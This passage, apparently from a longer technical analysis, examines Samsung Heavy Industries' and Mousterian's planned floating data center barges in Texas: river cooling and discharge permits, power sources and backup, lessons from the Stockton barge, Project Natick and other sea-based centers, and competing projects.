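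Mousterian's announcement, which Pipeline reproduces, promises "bulk non-evaporative cooling" that uses no potable water and "returns zero process discharge to the surrounding waterway". Press reports often dropped the word "process". TechRadar's *Samsung wants to bring a floating data center to Texas* says the system sends no discharge back into waterways, and Giella wrote that such centers do not discharge "substances".

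The barge's design has no evaporative cooling or large outdoor fans to release heat into the air, so almost all of the heat must go into the water.

The most likely explanation is that American water regulation distinguishes process wastewater from non-contact cooling water. Process wastewater has generally touched the materials or products of an industrial process, while non-contact cooling water only picks up heat through a metal wall. A barge could therefore pump more than 100,000 cubic meters of river water a day through its heat exchangers, return it 10°C warmer and still discharge no process wastewater.

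Mousterian could instead mean that no river water enters the barge. Tugs and ferries often cool their engines by circulating clean water through pipes on the outside of the hull, where the river carries the heat away. Such a barge would have no outlet, but it would warm the river just as much. The pipes would also need a large surface area. In slow water, each square meter of pipe might transfer 500 watts for each degree Celsius of difference between the water inside and the river. With an average difference of 8°C, 50 megawatts would need 12,500 square meters, about three times the underside of a barge 100 meters long and 40 wide. Designers could fit that area into bundles of tubes, but mussels and silt would collect on them and crews would have to clean them underwater.

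Other descriptions also suggest pumped water. W.Media's *Samsung to develop floating data centers with international partners* quotes a June statement that the concept uses "seawater cooling", and Miller (2026), in *Samsung*, writes that Mousterian's first development in Houston will tap local bodies of water. The Nautilus barge in California, which Ott-Wick worked on before Mousterian, also used the surrounding water as a heat sink, according to Data Centre Magazine (2022).

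If the barge pumps river water, Giella's version of the promise is harder to keep than Mousterian's. A barge that doses its intake with chlorine, or flushes silt and dead mussels off its screens, releases substances even though none comes from a "process". Mousterian could avoid the chlorine by using brushes, filters or ultraviolet light. It would also need to prevent leaks from the inner loops, which usually contain corrosion inhibitors and sometimes antifreeze.

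Cho warned Bloomberg that heated cooling water could cause environmental problems. *Data Centers and Water*, by Khatib, Pham and colleagues, also lists heated discharge as an ecological risk. Mousterian's wording does not address this concern. Addressing it would require figures for the water's flow and temperature rise and the position of the outlet, all of which regulators will need before they can set limits.

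### Texas rivers in August

Kim has not named the river, so its temperature is unknown. Slow lowland rivers in southeast Texas commonly reach about 30°C in late summer, so 32°C is a sensible temperature for testing a design. If each of the two heat exchangers between the river and the chips needs a temperature difference of 3 or 4°C, a 32°C river would mean coolant reaches the cold plates at about 39°C.

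Whether that is cool enough depends on the servers. *레노버 "냉동기 없이 45도 물로 AI 데이터센터 식힌다* (진, 2026) reports that typical water-cooled servers take water at 20 to 25°C. A Texas river cannot supply that in summer without a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The computer maker Lenovo says its system can cool hot components with water as warm as 45°C, without a chiller. That would leave the barge a margin of about 6°C on the worst days, minus any loss from slime on the plates. Lenovo is promoting a product, but other companies are also moving to warmer water. *엘리스그룹, B300 최적화 AI 데이터센터 구축한다…국내 첫 '온수 냉각' 적용* (한, 2026) reports that the Korean company Elice Group is building a data center for Nvidia's B300 chips with warm-water cooling.

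The chips are easier to cool than the rest of the equipment. In many liquid-cooled servers, cold plates catch most of the heat, but memory, network equipment and power supplies warm the air around them. If 15 percent of the heat goes into the air, the barge has to remove 7.5 megawatts from its server hall. Operators usually keep the air entering the servers at or below about 27°C, and water at 32°C cannot cool air to that temperature. A chiller could, but it would draw about 1.5 megawatts on hot days, more than half of the 2.5 megawatts that the river could save at a PUE of 1.1.

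Mousterian says its design eliminates "air-cooled chillers", but the design could still include a chiller that releases its heat into the river. Its chief executive, Min Suh, described the barges in April as "fully liquid-cooled", according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Headquartered Mousterian Emerges From Stealth to Create 'Floating Data Centers'*. If he meant that liquid would cool every component, the barge could do without chillers, but that depends on the servers the eventual tenant chooses.

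Servers that accept 45°C water also help SHI's competitors on land. On a 38°C afternoon, an outdoor radiator might return water at 43 to 45°C, which would be just cool enough for a building with the same servers to run without a chiller. The barge would have a few degrees more margin.

Limits on the temperature of the discharged water may be tighter than those set by the chips. River water that enters at 32°C and warms by 10°C leaves at 42°C, which is hot enough to kill many fish, and a discharge permit could well forbid it. Doubling the flow would lower the discharge temperature to 37°C. But pumping twice as much water through the same pipes and heat exchangers takes about eight times the power, or 1.3 megawatts instead of 160 kilowatts. SHI can avoid most of that increase by using wider pipes and more exchangers if it knows the discharge limit before it finishes the detailed engineering.

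The barge may also have to share the river's capacity to absorb heat. Mousterian wants to moor its data centers beside existing power plants, and Suh has pointed to water-cooled ones in particular. The company's Houston site is next to a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat of gas turbines to drive a steam turbine. A 500-megawatt plant of that type sheds very roughly 250 megawatts through its condenser, five times the heat of one barge. If the plant releases that heat into the same water, the barge could draw in already warm water, and regulators would have to consider the two discharges together. If the plant uses cooling towers instead, the river can absorb more heat from the barge.

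## Where the electricity would come from

SHI's first floating data center will probably run on electricity from land. In April 2026 the company promoted a barge that could generate its own power, but by November it planned to connect the Texas units to the local grid. A barge could run on LNG instead, but it would burn about 175 tonnes a day, and someone on land would have to supply the fuel.

### From onboard power to a cable

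Samsung Heavy Industries (SHI) offered onboard power generation in its April release, and a joint statement quoted by W.Media in June still presented it as a way to "ease pressure on shore grids". By July, the plan was for the first model to draw some of its power from the grid. On December 1, Voltgrid News, citing the Korean outlet E-Daily, reported that SHI would moor the Texas units near a riverbank and connect them to the local grid. Self-powered designs using fuel cells or small reactors had become a long-term idea.

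The plan has changed less than these statements suggest. SHI was describing a barge it could sell for many kinds of site, while Mousterian was looking for specific sites. Four days after SHI's April release, Marine Link's *Samsung Heavy Industries to Deliver Floating Data Centers in the U.S* (2026) reported that both companies wanted to put barges beside existing power plants, so the joint plan included power from land from the start.

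Accounts of the Texas project conflict on how that power would reach the barge. In May, Miller said a Houston-area site for several vessels was already "fully energized" and would operate behind the meter, meaning a power plant on or beside the site would supply it directly, bypassing the public grid. The Next Web's *Samsung wants to float AI data centres in Texas* also placed the first barge beside a gas-fired plant in Houston. Voltgrid News instead described a link to the local grid, which it said the project still needed.

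The reports may describe two sites, or one site with both kinds of supply, and outsiders cannot tell which until SHI names the river. The evidence best supports a main supply from land, because SHI's latest account and Mousterian's choice of sites both suggest it. The evidence for a direct supply is weaker because the August announcement in Pipeline puts the barges next to power plants but does not explain the wiring, and a barge there could still buy its electricity from the grid.

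### A cable from shore

At a PUE of 1.1, a barge with 50 megawatts of IT capacity needs 55 megawatts in total. A utility would deliver this power at high voltage to a substation on the bank. Cables with enough slack to follow the water level would run from there to the barge, where transformers would lower the voltage for the servers.

The cable itself is ordinary engineering. Delivering 55 megawatts at 34,500 volts, a common level for local American power lines, takes about 970 amperes, which two or three sets of heavy cables can carry. Ports already plug in large cruise ships that draw 10 megawatts or more. Mooring the barge near a riverbank avoids the longer, more expensive subsea cable it would need farther out.

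Finding a substation with 55 megawatts to spare is harder. Mousterian's Min Suh wrote in April that American projects wait more than five years for a grid connection, according to Dallas Innovates. A barge that joined the queue in late 2026 would get its power after 2031, so the 2028 target depends on a site with capacity already available. Miller's phrase "fully energized" suggests that Mousterian has one. But a new 55-megawatt customer has no automatic right to use a live connection at a power plant, and Texas paused new data center connections in August, according to The Next Web.

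### Direct supply from a neighboring plant

A power plant normally sends its electricity through a transformer and a meter to the public grid. In a behind-the-meter arrangement, the barge's cable branches off before that meter. The developer can then avoid waiting for new transmission lines, because the electricity travels only a few hundred meters.

Suh argues that many water-cooled power plants have unused capacity, either because they run well below full output or because the transmission lines are too full to carry all their power. One barge would take 11 percent of the output of a 500-megawatt plant. If that plant ran at 60 percent of capacity over the year, it would have an average of 200 megawatts idle, more than enough for two barges.

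Averages are misleading here because a data center runs around the clock. On a hot August evening, the same plant would probably run at full output for the grid, and any power it sent to the barge would be unavailable to other customers. Mousterian's promise of "no impact on ratepayers", as Miller relays it, is therefore convincing only if the plant's extra power cannot reach the grid. Such a constraint is less likely near Houston, where demand is high, than at a remote plant with weak power lines.

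The plant's owner would also want compensation for sales it gives up. Wholesale electricity in Texas can cost up to $5,000 a megawatt-hour during a shortage. At that price, supplying one barge for an hour would cost the owner $275,000 in lost revenue. The two sides could agree that the barge switches to its own generators during shortages. Even with a direct connection, the barge would need either the grid or onboard generators when the plant shuts down for repairs.

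### How a solid oxide fuel cell works

A solid oxide fuel cell (SOFC) gets electricity from gas through a chemical reaction across a thin ceramic layer, at roughly 600 to 850°C. With natural gas, which is mostly methane, the process has four steps:

1. Steam breaks the methane into carbon monoxide and hydrogen: CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂.
2. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes charged ions: O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻.
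3. The ions pass through the hot ceramic, which blocks electrons. On the fuel side they react with the hydrogen, H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻, and with the carbon monoxide, CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻.
4. The released electrons return to the air side through an outside circuit, and that current powers the servers.

Overall, the cell turns methane and oxygen into carbon dioxide and water, just as a flame does. But it generates electricity without first turning heat into motion, so it can be more efficient than an engine of similar size. Commercial systems convert about 50 to 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with typically 40 to 50 percent for a gas engine. Williams (2026), in *Bumhan Fuel Cell Unveils Korea's First 10 kW-Class Cascade SOFC*, reports 60.8 percent for a Korean system, but a barge would need 5,500 units of that size.

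Fuel cells work best at steady output. Quick temperature changes can crack the ceramic, and a load that rises faster than the fuel supply damages the cell. Heating a cell from cold takes hours. In AI training, thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, so a data center's demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds. Batteries can absorb these swings. A 15-megawatt swing lasting ten seconds involves only about 42 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars store, but the batteries must be able to deliver all 15 megawatts at once.

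Fuel cell installations on land have reached the size SHI needs. The American manufacturer Bloom Energy and its Korean partner SK Eternix announced an 80-megawatt installation in South Korea for 2025. In January 2026, the utility American Electric Power disclosed a $2.65 billion purchase of Bloom's cells under an option for about 900 megawatts. Most of the cells are for a site in Wyoming.

Experience at sea is far more limited. The cruise ship MSC World Europa, which entered service in 2022, carries a 150-kilowatt demonstration unit, and the barge would need more than 360 times that capacity. SHI and HD Hyundai were still preparing to test solid oxide cells on a large container ship in November 2026, according to *선박용 연료전지 상용화 경쟁···한화는 승인, 삼성·HD현대는 실증 준비* (이, 2026). Such trials are a demanding test, since a barge on a calm river should strain the ceramic less than a ship in waves.

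SHI signed its fuel cell memorandum with Morimura on November 9, according to 류 (2026) in *삼성重, 선박·데이터센터용 연료전지 개발…日 모리무라와 협력*. Bunker Index's *Samsung Heavy Industries and Japan's Morimura* gives 2028 as the target for commercial sales. The first barge is also targeted for 2028, and SHI would have to choose its power equipment well before delivery, so the Morimura cells will almost certainly be too late to be its main supply.

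Engines are the easier way to generate power on a hull. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries is supplying its American data center customers with generating sets based on a four-stroke marine engine, under two contracts reportedly worth 1.58 trillion won for 1,684 megawatts. That is about 940 million won a megawatt, or $650,000 at 1,450 won to the dollar. The American Electric Power purchase works out to at least $2.9 million a megawatt. The two prices may cover different equipment, but fuel savings would take years to make up the difference.

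### The fuel for one barge

The amount of LNG the barge needs follows from its electrical load and the efficiency of its generators:

fuel power = electrical load ÷ efficiency = 55 megawatts ÷ 0.55 = 100 megawatts

At 100 megawatts, the barge would use 8.64 million megajoules a day. A kilogram of LNG contains about 49.4 megajoules, so the barge would need about 175 tonnes a day, or roughly 390 cubic meters at 450 kilograms per cubic meter. Burning each tonne produces about 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which makes 480 tonnes a day, or 175,000 a year.

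| Generator | Efficiency | LNG per day | Carbon dioxide per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engine | 45% | 214 tonnes (475 m³) | 590 tonnes |
| Fuel cell | 55% | 175 tonnes (390 m³) | 480 tonnes |
| Fuel cell with the efficiency Williams reports | 60.8% | 158 tonnes (350 m³) | 435 tonnes |

Storing that much LNG is manageable, and SHI has built much larger LNG tanks. A week's supply for the fuel cells is about 2,700 cubic meters, which would need about 3,000 cubic meters of tank capacity because crews leave room for vapor. Two cylindrical tanks, each 8 meters across and 30 meters long, would hold it and cover about an eighth of the deck on a barge 100 meters long and 40 meters wide.

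Refilling the LNG tanks is the bigger problem. Road tankers carrying about 45 cubic meters each would have to make nine deliveries a day. If the river were deep enough, a small LNG supply barge with a capacity of 2,200 cubic meters could come every five or six days. If the tanks held only one week of fuel, a single late delivery could stop the servers, so two weeks of storage would be safer. A second 50-megawatt unit would double the number of deliveries.

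A site beside a gas-fired power plant already has a pipeline, so the barge's generators could burn pipeline gas, which usually costs less than delivered LNG. Each dollar saved per million British thermal units would cut one barge's fuel bill by about $3.3 million a year. But a modern combined-cycle plant can convert about 60 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so it would normally make more sense for the plant to burn the gas and send power to the barge.

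Fuel cells would not make the barge low-carbon either. At 55 percent efficiency they emit about 360 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the same as a good combined-cycle plant. But they make the carbon dioxide easier to capture, because they can keep it separate from the nitrogen in the air. DNV (2025), a classification society, announced a project with two HD Hyundai companies to develop capture equipment for shipboard fuel cells. If SHI captured all of the barge's emissions and stored them as a liquid, the carbon dioxide would fill about 440 cubic meters a day, and ships would have to remove more liquid than they delivered.

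### Backup power on a single hull

Tenants generally expect their servers to keep running through any single equipment failure. Batteries carry the load for the first few minutes, while backup generators start. Operators also install spare equipment. "N+1" means one more unit than the load requires, and "2N" means two complete sets. With 4.25-megawatt gas engines, for example, the barge would need 13 running at full load, 14 for N+1 and 26 for 2N.

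AI companies want different levels of protection against outages. A training run can save its progress and restart, although idle chips are expensive, while a service that answers customers' requests has to stay online. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is one indication of what a large tenant wants. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts more than five hundred 4.25-megawatt engines there for 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity, or about 1.5 megawatts of generation per megawatt of computing. The same ratio would give SHI's barge 76 megawatts of generation, or 18 engines of that size.

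A barge with a cable from shore could carry less fuel, because its generators would only run when the cable or the power plant failed. Generators covering the full load for 48 hours would burn about 660 cubic meters of diesel, and a hull has room for that below deck. LNG is less convenient as an emergency fuel because it slowly warms and evaporates in the tank. The operator would have to use the vapor, cool it back into a liquid or let the pressure build until the next delivery. The LNG tanks in the July design therefore make more sense for regular use than for emergencies.

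Extra engines help little if one accident can disable all of them. Converge Digest calls redundancy a significant challenge for floating data centers, and a fire or flood on a single hull could reach equipment that a land campus would spread over several buildings. SHI can draw on a good solution from its offshore work, where some drillships divide their engines and switchboards among compartments with fireproof and watertight walls, so that the ship can hold its position after losing one. SHI could divide the barge the same way and bring in two cables along separate routes. However, if both cables end at the same substation or power plant, the barge still needs its own generators.

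### Floating reactors

SHI is also developing a floating nuclear power plant that could one day supply data centers. The design that ABS (2025) approved in principle has two SMART100 reactors from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Each reactor would produce 110 megawatts, so the two together could supply four 55-megawatt barges.

This approval establishes even less about the reactors than the data center's certificate does about the barge, because ABS excluded the reactors from its workshop to identify hazards in the design. South Korea approved the SMART100's standard design in 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Korean floating SMR design certified*, but that approval does not allow anyone to operate the reactor on an American river.

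SHI signed a memorandum with the American engineering company Sargent & Lundy on July 21, 2026, to develop a floating platform for several types of nuclear reactor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Collaborates with U.S. Nuclear Design Firm*. The project was still at the conceptual design stage. A reactor would need a license and years of construction, so it would not be ready to power a data center planned for 2028.

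### Whether floating removes the power constraint

Putting a data center on water mostly changes what limits its power supply. A cable from shore requires a utility with spare capacity, a direct supply requires a power plant whose owner will sell, and onboard generation requires enough fuel. Cho Jin-kyun, the professor who estimated the cooling savings, told Bloomberg that power and communication lines must still come from land, according to Voltgrid News. A data center on a barge also adds to electricity demand just as one in a building does, and Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Giella that the state does not have the electricity for more data centers.

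Developers on land can also use each of these sources. The OpenAI campus in Shackelford County generates its own power on land, and a building beside Mousterian's Houston gas plant could connect to the same generators. Suh says that by placing barges next to stranded plants, "we reach power that land-based development cannot". This is true where a waterfront plant has unused power but no suitable land nearby. Such plants may exist, but the companies have not identified any. Dallas Innovates describes the Houston site as a "hybrid land-water site", so it has at least some land to build on and is a weak example of such a plant.

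A more distinctive advantage is that the owner could tow the barge to another site with a suitable mooring, cables and permits if a power plant closed or a grid connection fell through. A lender might value that, because a data center on land is worth much less without its power supply. Mobility would also let SHI start building before Mousterian had secured the final connection, although the buyer would then risk owning a finished barge with no power supply.

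## What existing data centers on and under water have shown

SHI plans to cool a barge with river water and power it from shore. A barge in Stockton, California, has operated this way for paying customers since 2021, but it has 6.5 megawatts of IT capacity, compared with the 50 megawatts SHI plans. Underwater data centers are much less useful as evidence for judging SHI's plan. SHI and Supermicro have agreed to test AI servers on the water but had announced no results by early December 2026.

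### The Stockton barge

Nautilus Data Technologies, where Mousterian's co-founder Chase Ott-Wick once worked, put its data center on a used hull. The hull is a 230-foot deck barge from 1969, according to *Data Barge* by EBDG, the project's naval architecture firm. EBDG oversaw the work to replace 125 tons of steel and add 700 tons of superstructure. Nautilus commissioned the facility in 2021, according to the data center trade publication DCD.

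Nautilus Data Technologies' *Stockton 1 Data Center* describes a layout close to the one SHI and Mousterian have outlined for Texas. One loop takes in, filters and returns water from the San Joaquin River, and a second, closed loop cools the servers. The closed loop runs under a vacuum, so a leak would suck air in instead of spraying water onto the servers. Electricity comes from a substation on land, and the backup generators have fuel for 26 hours at full load.

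MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* (2026), based on an interview with EBDG, puts the barge's capacity at 10 to 12 megawatts, while Nautilus puts it at 6.5. Nautilus's figure is more reliable for computing capacity because it is the amount the company rents out. The higher figure may refer to the power supply, since the barge's dedicated feed can carry about 10 megawatts.

Nautilus gives a PUE of 1.15 in all seasons at Stockton. That is good, but Google's data centers, nearly all of which are cooled without a nearby river, averaged 1.09 in 2024. The comparison supports the estimate that river water would save SHI's tenant only a few percent of its electricity. Nautilus promised in a video that its design would be 80 percent more energy efficient than a data center on land, according to Industry Insider — California's *For Stockton Data Barge, It’s All About Colocation, Colocation, Colocation*.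 That can't refer to total electricity, because most of it goes to the servers in either case. It could refer to the overhead, since 0.15 is 80 percent less than 0.75, the overhead of a building with a poor PUE of 1.75.

The most useful engineering figures for the Stockton barge are in its discharge permit. The *Amended Notice of Applicability* (2024) from California's Central Valley Regional Water Quality Control Board lists a flow of about 6.5 million gallons a day and an expected temperature rise of no more than 4°F (2.2°C). Together, these figures imply only about 2.7 megawatts of heat. If all 6.5 megawatts of servers ran at full load with the same flow, the water would warm by about 5.4°C, still well within the permit's limit of 20°F (11°C). The small temperature rise often cited for Stockton therefore probably reflects a partly loaded barge or a larger flow.

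EBDG's Mike Complita told MarineLink that studies before and during operation found negligible warming a short distance from the hull. SHI's barge would release nearly eight times as much heat at full load, so the finding is encouraging for a large river but doesn't show that warming would be negligible in a small one.

Protecting fish can also require a larger intake screen. Because the delta smelt, a protected fish, lives in the river at Stockton, the US Fish and Wildlife Service accepted an intake where water approaches the screen at 0.18 feet (about 5.5 centimeters) a second. At that speed, SHI's flow of 1.2 cubic meters a second would need 22 square meters of open screen, compared with 8 at 15 centimeters a second.

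When Nautilus put the barge up for sale, tenants were leasing 5.58 megawatts, or 86 percent of its capacity. San Joaquin County uses it for backup and disaster recovery, and DCD reports that the storage company Backblaze contracted for 1 megawatt and an unnamed AI company for 2.5. The AI contract is better evidence for SHI's purposes than the backup work, where a short outage may go unnoticed. But the 55 kilowatts per cabinet that Nautilus advertises as standard is less than half what a cabinet of Blackwell chips draws, though Nautilus says more is possible with liquid cooling.

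The business results are less encouraging than the technical ones. Nautilus asked $45 million for the whole complex, or $6.9 million per megawatt, and hoped to keep a 15 percent stake. It had turned to selling cooling equipment for other companies' data centers. Despite an 86 percent occupancy rate, it evidently did not build a second barge, and its plans for more became concepts that needed a partner. California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report 35* (2023) recommended letting Nautilus pledge its river lease as security for a loan of up to $43.8 million to refinance part of the construction cost. If Nautilus borrowed the full amount and still owed it, a sale at the asking price would have left little for the owners.

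It is unclear who owns the barge now. *'해상 데이터센터' 재부상…조선·해운사 선점 경쟁* (유, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Metro, reported in June 2026 that Nautilus had sold the barge in 2024. Tom's Hardware still named Nautilus as the operator that same month, but both reports could be right because Nautilus had offered to keep running the barge for a buyer. The sale listing, LoopNet's *1002 Embarcadero*, is no longer active and names no buyer. The barge was still operating in January 2026, according to MarineLink.

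### Microsoft's Project Natick

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best-known experiment with servers in the sea, and supporters of floating data centers often cite its low failure rate. Microsoft sank a first capsule in the Pacific for 105 days in 2015. In spring 2018 it lowered a second, the Northern Isles, 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Data Center Knowledge, the second capsule was 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, and held 12 racks of servers with a power load of 240 kilowatts. Two Blackwell cabinets would use as much electricity as the whole capsule.

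DCD reports that Microsoft left 855 servers underwater for 25 months and eight days and ran another 135 in an ordinary data center for comparison. (Microsoft's own account puts 864 servers in the capsule.) The results were:

| Location | Servers | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | 855 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% |

This is the basis for Microsoft's claim that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth of the rate on land. The difference is very unlikely to be luck. If both groups had been equally reliable, the chance of eight or more of the 14 failures occurring in the small land group would have been less than 1 in 5,000. The exact ratio is much less certain because there were so few failures. A standard calculation puts the failure rate on land at about 3 to 24 times the rate underwater.

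But the experiment cannot show that being underwater lowered the failure rate. Microsoft had filled the capsule with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than the oxygen in air does, and nobody could enter and accidentally bump a cable or remove the wrong part. The project's engineers suspected that these two conditions were the main reasons for the low failure rate. Microsoft did not run a comparison group in a sealed, nitrogen-filled room on land, so the effect of the water cannot be separated from that of the nitrogen. The team hoped to use the finding in data centers on land.

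Technicians can't work in a nitrogen-filled hall without breathing equipment, and SHI's barge would need technicians often. Genco's *Floating Data Centers* links to a report on a training run at Meta in which a cluster of 16,384 chips failed about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a barge with 30,000 chips would have about 15 failures a day. Many failures need only a restart, but some need a new part. Microsoft's plan for sealed capsules was to switch off failed servers and replace everything after about five years. That makes sense for cheap servers that seldom fail, but much less sense for AI chips, which are expensive and work in tightly connected groups.

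Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended Project Natick. "My team worked on it, and it worked," Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, told DCD, but she said she was not building underwater data centers anywhere. The company gave no reason. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* cites outside experts who said the idea was never practical for businesses, and Kshetri mentions permits and the wish to upgrade equipment faster as possible causes. The capsule was certainly hard to access, since lowering and raising it each took a full day and required unusually calm seas. A barge doesn't have that problem. Natick's end is therefore weak evidence against SHI's barge, and its failure rate is equally weak evidence in favor.

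### HiCloud's center off Shanghai

HiCloud's underwater center is the largest on or under water by stated capacity, and unlike Natick it runs AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the $226 million facility has a capacity of 24 megawatts and nearly 2,000 servers, including clusters of graphics chips from China Telecom. The builders finished construction in October 2025, ran trials in February 2026 and began full commercial operation in May, but Caixin Global (2026) dates the commercial launch to February.

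The center may not be running at its full 24 megawatts. Data Center Map's *HiCloud Lingang UDC* describes two phases, the first a 2.3-megawatt demonstration, and China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) still called the center a "demonstration project" when it opened. The number of servers is compatible with either figure. Two thousand servers would draw 12 kilowatts each at 24 megawatts, which is typical of machines with eight powerful AI chips, or 1.15 kilowatts each at 2.3 megawatts, which is typical of ordinary servers. China Telecom's clusters are only part of the total, so the real load is probably well below 24 megawatts, and it is safer to treat that figure as the planned size.

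According to University of Georgia's *China Opens World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*, the first phase of HiCloud's center is designed for a PUE of no more than 1.15. This target matches Stockton's figure. Kshetri reports that the center uses at least 30 percent less electricity than traditional data centers. For a PUE of 1.15 to produce that saving, the traditional data center would need a PUE of about 1.64, which is far worse than a new AI building should achieve.

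For SHI, the center is mainly useful as a demonstration that seawater can cool AI servers in commercial use. HiCloud already had some experience with this from an underwater center it opened off Hainan in 2023. But its modules sit still on the seabed with no staff inside, so they provide no information about waves, damp air in a server hall or routine repairs. A published failure rate for HiCloud's AI servers would still show whether Natick's result holds for hotter and more complicated machines.

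### The Yokohama platform

The trial near Yokohama is more like a barge in one respect, because its server containers sit above the water in sea air. Kshetri reports that it opened in 2025 and that solar panels on the same platform supply the power, with batteries for storage. The test continues until March 2027.

Its power system would not scale to SHI's barge. Solar panels produce roughly 30 watts per square meter averaged over day and night, so a 55-megawatt barge would need about 1.8 square kilometers of them. Panels covering a 100-by-40-meter barge deck would supply about 120 kilowatts, enough for one Blackwell cabinet.

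The platform could still provide useful data on salt and humidity. SHI would benefit most if the operators reported how often servers failed compared with identical ones on land, and how much salt got past the containers' filters. Results in spring 2027 would arrive about when SHI needs an order to meet its 2028 target.

### How water and motion damage servers

Natick's capsule protected its servers from nearly all the risks SHI lists: salty air, rapid changes in humidity, vibration and tilt. These risks damage servers in different ways, and mooring in a river reduces some far more than others.

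**Salt.** Wind carries tiny droplets of seawater inland, which can leave salt on circuit boards. Dry salt does little harm, but above about 75 percent relative humidity, ordinary salt absorbs enough moisture from the air to dissolve into a film that conducts electricity. Metal can then dissolve from one contact and build up on its neighbor as a thin thread that eventually bridges the gap and causes a short circuit. Sea salt also contains magnesium compounds that absorb moisture at much lower humidity, so the operator has to filter out the salt as well as keep the air fairly dry.

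Water condenses on any surface colder than the air's dew point. On a spring day in Texas with air at 25°C and 75 percent humidity, the dew point is about 20°C, so pipes carrying river water at 16°C would drip. In August the river is usually warmer than the dew point, and the pipes would stay dry. The operator can prevent condensation by drying the air in the hall or by keeping the clean-water loop a few degrees above the dew point.

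Engines, pumps and passing ships make a hull vibrate. Hard drives are the most sensitive parts, because the head has to stay over a track less than a ten-thousandth of a millimeter wide. AI servers mostly use solid-state storage, which has no moving parts, but they also have thousands of electrical contacts and hose couplings. Years of slight rubbing can wear the plating off a contact and let it oxidize, and a loose coupling can leak. A barge with shore power would run its engines only for tests and emergencies, which would remove the main source of vibration.

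When a barge tilts 5 degrees, a Blackwell cabinet weighing about 1.4 tonnes pulls sideways with a force equal to the weight of about 120 kilograms, so it needs strong fastenings. Tilt can also move air bubbles through a cooling loop or let a pump suck in air. But a wide barge on a river hardly tilts. If SHI's barge were 100 meters long, 40 wide and 4 deep in the water, moving 100 tonnes of equipment 10 meters to one side would tilt it by only about 0.15 degrees.

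Motion is therefore a minor concern for the Texas barge but a serious one for SHI's later offshore model. Complita likewise told MarineLink that protected harbors pose little risk, while exposed sites make motion control "a serious design consideration". Salt and humidity matter even on calm water, especially near the coast, where a river can be salty.

Liquid cooling makes both easier to manage. A hall cooled with outside air has to draw in enormous volumes of it, which brings in salt. A liquid-cooled hall can recirculate nearly all its air and take in only enough fresh air for the staff. If fans keep the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, air leaks out through gaps instead of in. This could give SHI some of the benefit of Natick's sealed capsule without filling the hall with nitrogen.

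### What SHI and Supermicro plan to test

Under their June 2026 agreement, Samsung Heavy Industries (SHI) handles the protection against salt, damp and motion, and Supermicro tests the servers. SHI did not give a location, start date or number of servers for the tests, or say what failure rate would count as a pass.

Those details matter because a small test can find only large problems. Testing a few cabinets on a barge would quickly reveal a leaking coupling, dripping pipes or a filter that lets salt through, but detecting a moderate rise in failures takes far more machines. In Microsoft's comparison, about 3 percent of the servers on land failed each year. If river air doubled that rate to 6 percent, Supermicro would need to run about 750 servers on the water and another 750 on land for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. AI servers fail more often than ordinary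 ones, so fewer might be enough, but the test would still be large and costly.

Laboratories can compress years of wear into weeks with vibrating tables and chambers filled with salt fog. These tests are good for comparing two filters or connectors, but less reliable for predicting how many servers will fail in a particular river, because real corrosion depends on how salt, moisture and heat combine over time.

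A one-year trial that began in December 2026 would end months after SHI needs its order, so the first tenant would probably have to sign before seeing the results. Supermicro sells servers, so it has a commercial interest in a good outcome. A hyperscaler that uses its own chips would also want to test those.

A tenant could accept this uncertainty if SHI or the operator paid for any extra failures. On a barge with 400 cabinets of 18 servers each, if an extra 3 percent of the servers failed each year, there would be about 216 more repairs a year, or four a week, which would be a tolerable expense. A fault that let salt into a whole hall would be much worse, but even a small trial on the water has a good chance of catching that kind of fault before SHI builds the barge.

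Genco, a vice president at ABS, argues that floating is the easy part and that the difficulty is "delivering hyperscale-level availability in a maritime environment". He gives the usual target as 99.999 percent, which allows just over five minutes of downtime a year. He points out that operators of offshore oil and gas vessels also lose large sums when their equipment stops and have decades of experience in predicting faults. That experience applies to the pumps, generators and switchboards that ships and data centers share, but offshore operators have no comparable experience with tens of thousands of AI chips. ABS earns money from certifying offshore structures, so Genco isn't neutral.

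### Floating data centers still in development

Several companies could open a floating data center of more than 20 megawatts before SHI or at about the same time. The table lists them with SHI's project.

| Project | Size | Design | Status | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsui OSK Lines | 20 to 73 MW | Converted ship | Pilot project, with demand still under study in June 2026 | 2027 |
| Keppel, Singapore | 25 MW | New four-story floating building | Construction began in 2026 | 2028 |
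| SHI and Mousterian | 50 MW per unit | New barge | Basic design nearly complete, no construction order | Mid-2028 |
| Hanwha Ocean | 60 MW | New floating design | Certification of basic design by November 2026 | Not given |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Barge at a jetty | Approval in principle in July 2026 | Not given |

Mitsui OSK Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, has the earliest planned opening date, 2027. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that MOL was "building" a 73-megawatt center with Karpowership, a Turkish operator of floating power plants. 유 more cautiously describes MOL as pursuing a pilot of 20 to 73 megawatts with Kinetics, a company linked to Karpowership, and checking demand with the Japanese technology company Hitachi. TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026) describes the work with Hitachi as the conversion of existing vessels. Reusing a hull should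 save time and money, as it did at Stockton. But MOL will probably struggle to open in 2027, because it doesn't yet know how much demand there is or how large the center will be.

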